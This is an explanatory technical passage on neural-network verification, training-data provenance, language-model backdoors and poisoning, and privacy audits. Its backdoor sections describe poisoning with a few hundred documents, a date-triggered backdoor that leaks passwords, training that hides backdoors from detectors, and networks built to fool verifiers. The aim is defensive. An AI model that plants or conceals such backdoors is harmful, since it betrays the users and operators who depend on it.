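ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network blocks a file whenever y is positive. For a file with x = (1.0, 0.5), y is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network blocks it. The tester wants to know whether the network would still block the file if an attacker changed each input by up to 0.2, so that x₁ could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

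Interval arithmetic is the quickest method. It follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂, and so h₁ | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₂, and so h₂ | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 |
| y | 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 1.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.3 |

This proves nothing, because y might be negative. It doesn't reveal an attack either, because the value −0.3 combines the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.2, and no file can have both values of x₁.

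An exact analysis keeps track of the inputs. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are always positive here, so ReLU changes nothing and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5

Since x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, y lies between 0.1 and 0.9. y is therefore always positive, which proves that no permitted change gets the file through.

With ε = 0.3, the analysis becomes harder. Now x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so ReLU may or may not turn it into zero, and the verifier has to consider two cases:

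- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Both inputs are at least 0.7, so y is at least 0.9 and the file stays blocked.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂ − 0.5 as before, but x₂ can now be as low as 0.2. At x = (1.0, 0.2), y is −0.1 and the file gets through.

The second case supplies a counterexample, which a tester can check by running the network once.

### The trade between speed and completeness

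A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it often returns "unknown". The exact analysis is complete, but every neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion.

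Exact solvers use general-purpose software for this search. In one common approach, which works well on small networks, the verifier gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, and an optimisation program looks for a combination that violates the requirement.

The other main family starts from linear bounds. For each neuron, the verifier computes two linear formulas in the inputs rather than two numbers, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. In the worked example with ε = 0.2, this already gives y = 2x₂ − 0.5 exactly, because neither ReLU was undecided. For an undecided ReLU, straight lines only approximate the bend. If the resulting bounds on y are too loose, the verifier branches: it picks an undecided neuron and computes tighter bounds for each of its two cases. It keeps splitting until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample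 or run out of time. Graphics processors can work on many branches at once, which makes this approach much faster.

### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and uses an exact solver on some smaller networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied greatly between kinds of network:

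| What the networks do | Weights and other parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 s | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognise 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
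| Recognise objects with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognise objects with a large older network | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on the network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of those problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. It failed to solve many problems on transformers less than a thousandth of that size, whose calculations are harder to bound with straight lines. The participants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include, so the 94% is not the chance of verifying an arbitrary network.

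The malware result may be less encouraging for the shop than it looks. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that tries one standard attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 149 of the same 150 problems. Its developer included it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

### Randomized smoothing

A verifier of this kind analyses the network's internal calculations. Randomized smoothing needs only its outputs, so it works on much larger classifiers. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed version g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the verdict that f gives most often. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it as

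g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, g gives the same verdict for every input within a radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

R is a straight-line distance. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

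The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the noisy copies that get a different verdict lie in one direction from x, beyond a flat boundary. If p = 0.9, at most 10% of the copies get a different verdict. For 10% of the noise to reach past it, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. As the attacker moves x towards the boundary, more copies cross it, but the majority verdict changes only when half of them do, which happens when x itself reaches the boundary. With more than two classes, the formula in *Position* (2025) also uses the probability of the second most likely class and can give a larger radius.

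Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate a lower bound from samples, as they do when a security test finds no failures. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, the 95% lower bound is about 0.997, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.37. Doubling that radius by sampling alone would take more than 150 million copies, again all with the same verdict. Raising σ instead would take less computation, but f would then have to recognise much noisier inputs.

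The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it applies to g rather than f. The shop would have to run its classifier many times on every attachment to get this guarantee.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and has been proved to keep getting right under any change up to a stated size. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier certified 66.0% for changes of up to 2 steps in each colour value, on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a different network classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were certified. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so training a network to be easy to verify makes it considerably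 less accurate.

Certified accuracy can also be low because the verifier ran out of time. A wider version of the first network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on another 14.3% of the images, and the network may well be robust on some of those.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing methods by the total change to an image's values. An established method certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a total change of 0.5 and 29.2% against 3.0. The paper's method reaches 86.1% and 81.0%, but it replaces the network around each input with a linear approximation, so its figures apply to the real network only as far as the approximation matches it.

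Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, while a test with real attacks gives an upper bound. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed detector resisted fixed attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. An adaptive attack might have narrowed that gap.

### How little a small distance covers

The linear malware classifier from the earlier search shows how a correct proof can miss the attack. It gave a ransomware file a score of 1.2, and the assistant blocked anything above 0.5. Changing each of the 1,000 features by ε lowers the score by at most

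1,000 × 0.01 × ε = 10ε

The score therefore stays above 0.5 for every ε below 0.07. This is a complete proof of local robustness, but a ransomware attacker is not limited to shifts below 0.07, and shifting each feature by 0.1 still gets the file through.

The sentence benchmark in the competition is meant to group inputs by meaning instead of distance. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The benchmark tests whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside each box, and the classifier fails this test for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of the failures may occur at points that don't correspond to any real sentence, since a box also contains the points between the rewordings. A rewording that the designers did not think of may also fall outside the box, where the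 proof doesn't apply.

Local robustness also covers only the inputs the tester chose, so an attacker can look for failures among other files. Researchers are trying to prove guarantees for all inputs, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). But any classifier that gives two verdicts has to switch between them somewhere, so a global requirement must allow exceptions near that boundary.

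### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. Rounding errors can change the verdict when the margin is close to zero, though not in the worked example, where the errors are tiny and y stays at least 0.1 above zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for cases where rounding matters and found inputs that violated robustness results from a complete verifier.

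Careful rounding in the verifier does not fully solve the problem, because the shop's server may add numbers in a different order from the one the verifier assumed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An honest supplier's classifier is unlikely to contain such a trick, but the shop couldn't rely on a robustness proof to trust a classifier from a supplier it distrusts.

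The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to break a requirement's limits slightly, so one verifier could prove the requirement while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers, while the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can escape notice if no tool finds a counterexample. On the small transformers, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers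 had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so it's unclear from this result whether ACT is far better at transformers or wrong about some of these problems.

The seL4 proofs are less exposed to this because a small, separate program can check them. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require network verifiers to produce checkable proofs as well.

### Small controllers with clear requirements

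These objections are much weaker when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The 45 collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 neurons each and select turn advice based on five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation. A range of those numbers can describe a class of encounters, such as an intruder straight ahead and closing. An engineer can state which advice would be unacceptable there, and a proof then covers every encounter in the range, not just those close to one example. Three verifiers solved all 186 of these problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first tried them, some took days and others never finished. The 47 counterexamples also show engineers where a network violates its requirements.

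Other benchmarks cover the stability of a controller for a small drone and the estimated remaining life of aircraft parts. The shop might benefit from the same approach if it added a small network that scored customers for refund fraud. It could require that more past refunds never lower the score, and a verifier could try to prove this for every customer. A proof would rule out one way of gaming the score, though it would not show that the score is accurate.

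### Attempts on language models

Proving properties of the shop's language model is much further out of reach. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the small transformers that the competition's winner had so much trouble with. Current language models are far larger than GPT-2.

The range of inputs is an even bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in the worst case. A practical proof has to restrict the inputs to a set with a compact description, and nobody has such a description for all the emails a dishonest customer might write.

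Researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on individual attention layers of GPT-2, the parts that combine information from different tokens. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model to interpret it. They prove limits on how far these substitutes can depart from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. Their verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model, so they check each layer separately, and the combined results don't guarantee anything about the final output.

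In the same study, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next predicted token in 21% of cases. Strict local robustness therefore does not hold for many inputs, and a better verifier would only confirm this. A different next token is often harmless, so the tester needs a requirement that separates harmless changes from dangerous ones.

Smoothing has gone a little further. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies that a language model's predictions stay the same when a limited number of words are replaced with synonyms. That guarantee doesn't cover a fake staff note, which adds new sentences to an email. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers agents' tool calls, but only against tampering with the training data. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current guarantees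 mostly don't cover attacks on how models follow instructions.

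## Checking what the training data put into the model

A robustness proof covers inputs close to the examples a tester picked, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger changes the input by more than the proof allows. Someone may have planted the backdoor in the training data months earlier. Programmers have a fairly good way to check where a program came from, and a tester would like a similar check for a model's weights.

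### From source to program, and from data to weights

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that computers run. Suppose the shop downloads its mail parser as a compiled program. Even if reviewers have read every line of the published source, the shop doesn't know whether the program was compiled from that source or from a version with extra code.

People can answer this question with a reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* requires that anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. People usually check this by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that almost certainly differ if a single bit differs. If several organisations build the parser separately and their hashes all match the download's, an attacker would have had to compromise every one of them. According to OpenSSF's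 glossary entry *Reproducible Build*, third parties can agree on the correct result this way and treat any deviation as suspect. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, made the practice compulsory in 2026. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now holds back new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that can no longer be reproduced.

A model's training data take the place of source code, but they are harder to review. Nobody can read all of the data line by line. A language model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, may train on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person nearly 1,500 years to read without a break. Reading a record also reveals less than reading a line of code. A harmless file correctly labeled "harmless" looks fine on its own, even if an attacker has submitted hundreds like it to manipulate the model.

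Repeating the training is also hard. It costs about as much as the original run, and the rounding differences that can change a model's answers also affect training, where each step builds on the last. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that such small effects can cause two runs with identical settings to produce meaningfully different models. A mismatch between the original weights and the retrained ones is therefore normal and doesn't point to tampering.

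This is starting to change. The same paper reports that the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result again on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. Outsiders need bitwise reproducibility because they rarely own the developer's machines. *OPEN-1B* provides it for one training run, with a tool that lets anyone recheck any single step on an ordinary computer. If an attacker had altered one of 100,000 steps, a person who rechecked 1,000 at random would have only a 1% chance of catching it, but a large group could divide up the steps.

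Even repeating the training exactly shows only that this data and this program produced these weights. If the data is poisoned, everyone who repeats the training gets the same backdoor.

### Thompson's compiler

Conventional code has its own version of this problem. Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture from 1983, showed how to hide a backdoor in a program whose source is clean. The attack goes like this:

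1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login and adds a secret way in.
2. Change it again so that it also recognises its own source, and adds both changes to any new compiler it builds.
3. Compile this version once, install the result, and restore the original source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new compiler and every login program has the backdoor. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) repeats the attack in practice. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). A reproducible build doesn't help if everyone starts from the same bad compiler, because they all reproduce the same backdoor.

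Attackers have since used the general idea. In 2015, some developers downloaded XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that put malware into the apps they built. The blog post *the compiler that lies to you pt1* mentions this case and a remedy, diverse double-compiling, which David Wheeler proposed in 2005. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler will have different machine code from the suspect one but should behave the same way, since both come from the same source. The tester then compiles that source again with the resulting compiler and with the suspect one. The two outputs should match bit for bit, and if they don't, one of the compilers may have added something.

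The remedy relies on the source code to determine what the program should do, but training data don't determine what a model should do on a new file, so two models can give different results even if nobody tampered with either. Thompson's argument also concerns one suspicious tool, which a team can replace, whereas any of a model's millions of training records could be the problem, and many may come from strangers.

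### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on the most text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

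The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the average document had about 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones.

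The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to change the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a more complicated one may take more than 250 poisoned examples. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger switched a model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The safest conclusion is that a defender shouldn't count on a large amount of clean data to offset a small amount of poisoned data.

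Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes earlier work in which Anthropic showed that backdoors can survive safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised training has removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that would worry the shop more than gibberish. Its training conversations come in pairs that are identical except that the poisoned copy has a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sends out passwords. The trained agent gives users the same reply either way. If the shop had tested such an agent in 2025 using the current date, it would have found nothing wrong. Testers of conventional code look for "time bombs" by setting the computer's clock forward. The shop's tester can do the same with the date in the model's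 instructions, but this only works for triggers that somebody thinks to try.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

The largest public effort to find backdoors without knowing the trigger was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models for which the tester has clean examples to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave with suspicious consistency. It takes far more computation but did best overall as the models grew.

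The results depended heavily on the test set. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by the chance that they rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one round with language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the scores varied widely, with the lowest at about 0.5. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, detectors scored only slightly lower on weak backdoors. Still, unreliable backdoors matter to the shop, because a gang can try one repeatedly.

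Clean models also set off false alarms because they learn shortcuts from their data, such as linking cows with grass. An outsider may be able to exploit such a shortcut as if somebody had planted it. Whether it was planted hardly matters to the shop, which has reason to worry about any reliable way past the classifier, but it matters more if the shop wants to accuse a supplier. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, and their programme left out models with more than about seven billion parameters.

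Microsoft's scanner relies on a language model's tendency to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests pieces of this text for other signs of a backdoor. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

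In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft warns that the scanner is weaker when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and that it needs access to the model's weights. The shop therefore can't use it on a model it rents over the internet.

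A third method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. These measurements are nearly useless on their own because any fine-tuning of the same model strengthens much the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the measurements for a few clean fine-tuned versions and looks for a token that stands out. For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

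The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar had set aside for the final test, on models with a few hundred million parameters. Khilar then played an attacker who knew about the method and penalised the measurement that reveals the backdoor during training. The method failed on every model trained this way, while the backdoor still worked every time. Prompt injection filters and other backdoor detectors have the same weakness. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each new detector exploits traces that current attacks leave, and later attacks are designed to hide them.

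A scan can give a useful lead even when it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person who saw them would know what to try next.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

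Better detectors will not completely solve the problem if the supplier is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this that differ in what the tester can see.

A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier and hide it from testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a small mechanism that reads an insignificant part of the input, such as the last digits of a few numbers, as a message with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The trainer holds the secret key and can alter any input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof that the backdoor stays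 hidden assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, and secure websites rely on the same assumption. It doesn't show that the mechanism would stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

The second result covers a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The trainer runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. For one kind of network, based on random Fourier features, no efficient algorithm can tell these numbers from untampered ones if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern along a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. Experts believe both assumptions but have not proved them.

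Later work has extended the result but also weakened its practical meaning. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an attacker without the key to the random Fourier construction can alter inputs more effectively than the key holder. Their own backdoor, however, gives its owner a large advantage, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester detect it. It makes the network process two very different inputs almost identically. The backdoor requires a deep network with a fixed random first layer and limits on the other layers.

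Choudhary and colleagues extend the approach to the kinds of image classifier that people use in practice. Again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they prove that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored network from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. On one standard set of photographs, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. A buyer who had the untouched original could compare it with the backdoored network.

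All these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only slip records into the training data has less power. Suppose the attacker labels *m* examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and training on them produces a model that follows the rule. Then the training procedure has learned the rule from *m* examples. A defender who obtains *m* labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about equally well. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

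Kaneko's proof that a defender can reconstruct the rule assumes the defender has already collected enough triggered inputs. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The result would help the shop after a series of successful attacks, when it has the gang's emails on file, but not before the first attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the training ran as agreed. Reproducible training would serve the same purpose. These checks help a buyer that only rents computers, but not one that also depends on the supplier to choose the data and the training program.

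### Secrets in code and secrets in a model

Training can also put information into a model that nobody meant to include. Programmers have a similar problem with passwords left in source code. A secret scanner searches every file, including old versions, for strings that look like keys or passwords. When it finds one, a programmer removes it from the code and cancels it. The scanner can miss secrets that don't match the patterns it knows.

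A tester can't search a model's weights for a customer's address. A language model that has memorised the address stores it only as a raised probability of certain tokens after certain text. The tester has to look for it by running the model, and a clean result covers only the prompts tried. The shop can still run an ordinary scanner over old mail before training on it, which takes much less work than looking for leaks afterwards. If a password has already leaked into a model, the shop can solve the problem by cancelling it, but there is no equivalent fix for a customer's address.

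A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the training data is a collection of complaints, learning that someone's letter was in it reveals that they complained. Models usually do better on examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack guesses "yes" whenever the model's loss on the record, ℓ(f_w(x), y), is below some threshold. Testers should report how many real members the attack identifies at a low false positive rate, such as 1%. An average over all records can hide the harm, because an attack that is right 51% of the time overall may be almost always right about a few unusual people. The members and non-members used in the test also have to be similar. If all the members are emails from 2024 and all the non-members are from 2026, the attack may only be telling old emails from new ones.

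Extraction recovers the training record itself. The tester can give the language model the first half of an email from its training data and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Some matches are weak evidence, since a model can finish a standard returns notice without having memorised any particular copy.

Canaries avoid this difficulty. A canary is a made-up secret that the tester puts into the data before training. For example, the tester might add the sentence "The alarm code for the Leeds warehouse is 482913", with a code drawn at random from the million possible six-digit codes. After training, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each of the million codes, and ranks them from most to least likely. The exposure of the canary is

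exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the true code comes first, the exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. Because the code was random, a model that never learned it would be equally likely to put it at any rank. An exposure of 10 bits or more would therefore occur by chance for only about one canary in a thousand.

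Exposure can reveal a leak that ordinary prompting misses. If the right code ranks 1,000th out of a million, the model would probably never write it when asked, but an attacker who could see the model's probabilities would need only a thousand guesses to find it. The shop's customers see only the replies, so the tester should also try to extract the canaries by email, as a customer would. The tester should plant some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times, since models memorise repeated text more easily. The tester can't use this method on a rented model whose training finished before the shop began renting it.

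### What differential privacy guarantees

Leakage tests can find memorised data, whereas differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one record. Let A be a training procedure, let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in a single record, and let S be any collection of possible models. The procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for all such D, D′ and S,

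P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing a customer's email can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 but nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which on its own is a very weak guarantee. Trainers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how far each record can shift the weights at every step and then adding random noise. Both measures tend to make the model less accurate.

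The differential privacy guarantee applies to one record, and the trainer decides what counts as a record. If a customer's address appears in 30 emails and each email is a record, the exponent in the customer's guarantee can be 30 times as large. For the same reason, differential privacy offers little protection against poisoning with many records. Even with ε = 0.1, the bound for 250 poisoned records allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The guarantee also doesn't cover an address that the shop's software looks up and adds to the model's input for a particular reply.

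Unlike most properties of a model, differential privacy has an exact definition, and it depends on the training program, which is conventional code. Mathematicians can prove that the algorithm is private, and reviewers can check whether the code follows it. A programmer who forgets to cap one kind of update, or adds too little noise, breaks the guarantee without causing a visible error.

Audits look for such mistakes with membership inference. If the guarantee holds, no attack can identify members at a rate higher than

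true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose a supplier claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, and an auditor's attack identifies 40% of training-set members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If the claim were true, the attack could identify at most 2.7% of members at that false positive rate. The audit implies that ε is at least ln(0.40 / 0.01), or about 3.7, so either the code or the analysis is wrong.

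Measuring these rates directly may require training hundreds of models with and without a canary. Another method needs only one training run. The auditor makes 1,000 canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the data, and then guesses from the model's behaviour which ones were included. If the claimed guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0 holds, no more than about 73% of the guesses should be right, apart from luck. If 800 are right, the claim is almost certainly false. If only 550 are right, the auditor may have used a weak attack, so the evidence for the guarantee still has to come from the proof and the code review.

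### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Software suppliers use several kinds of records to show where a program came from, and they have begun to use them for models. One is the bill of materials, a list of components. For a program, it lists the libraries inside, and for a model, it can also list the data sets, the base model and the training software.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
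|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made that file, and whether it was any good |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular secret key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest, and whether a thief has the key |
| Model signature | The same, for the weights, settings and vocabulary files together | How the model behaves |
| Signed training record | A named party states that certain data and code produced these weights | Whether the statement is true, and whether the data contained poison |
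| Bill of materials for AI | The supplier's list of data sets, base models and software | Whether the list is complete, and what each data set taught the model |

A model signature covers all the files because an attacker could change the model's behaviour without touching the weights, for example by editing the settings. It would stop someone from replacing the shop's classifier on its way from the supplier, but like any signature, it doesn't show that the signed files are harmless.

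A tool can often compare a conventional program with its bill of materials and find a library that the supplier forgot to list. Nobody can recover a list of training data sets from a model's weights. Membership inference may give some evidence that the supplier trained on an unlisted data set, but it can't show that the supplier's list is complete.

These records are most useful when someone later discovers a problem in the training data. If a public malware collection turns out to have contained poisoned samples last spring, a company can look up whether its classifier was trained on that collection. Without a bill of materials, it would have to ask the supplier and rely on someone's memory.

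### A classifier that learns from user reports

Suppose the shop retrains its attachment classifier every Sunday. Employees and customers can mark attachments as "malicious" or "harmless", and each week the newly marked files are added to a collection of 200,000 older ones. This keeps the classifier up to date but also lets strangers supply part of its training data.

A ransomware gang could open 50 customer accounts and use each one to report five harmless documents as harmless. All 250 documents contain the same unusual block of unused data. If the classifier learns that this block marks a safe file, the gang can add it to ransomware. Running the reported files in a sandbox wouldn't expose the attack, because every label is true. It is uncertain whether 250 files would be enough, since Souly and colleagues studied language models, but the gang can easily try again every week.

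The shop's small classifier takes much less computing to train than a large language model, so the shop can more easily repeat the training as a check. It can save each week's files with their hashes, reporters and dates, fix the software versions and random starting values, and train again on a second computer of the same type. If the software is deterministic, the two sets of weights should match. A match would be close to a reproducible build and would show that nobody had altered the weights after training.

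To look for poison, the tester can retrain the model without the reports from recently opened accounts and compare its verdicts with those of the full version. This test is conclusive but usually too expensive, though this shop can run it. The two versions might agree completely on ordinary files, because those files don't contain the gang's block. The tester should therefore collect pieces of data shared by many of the week's reports, insert them into known malware without breaking it, and check whether the full version gives these files lower scores. A program can do this overnight. It will miss a trigger that is less obvious than a shared block, and a patient gang can wait until its accounts no longer count as new.

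The tester also needs a fixed set of test files that user reports cannot change. If new reports went into the test set too, the gang's documents would affect whether the classifier passed.

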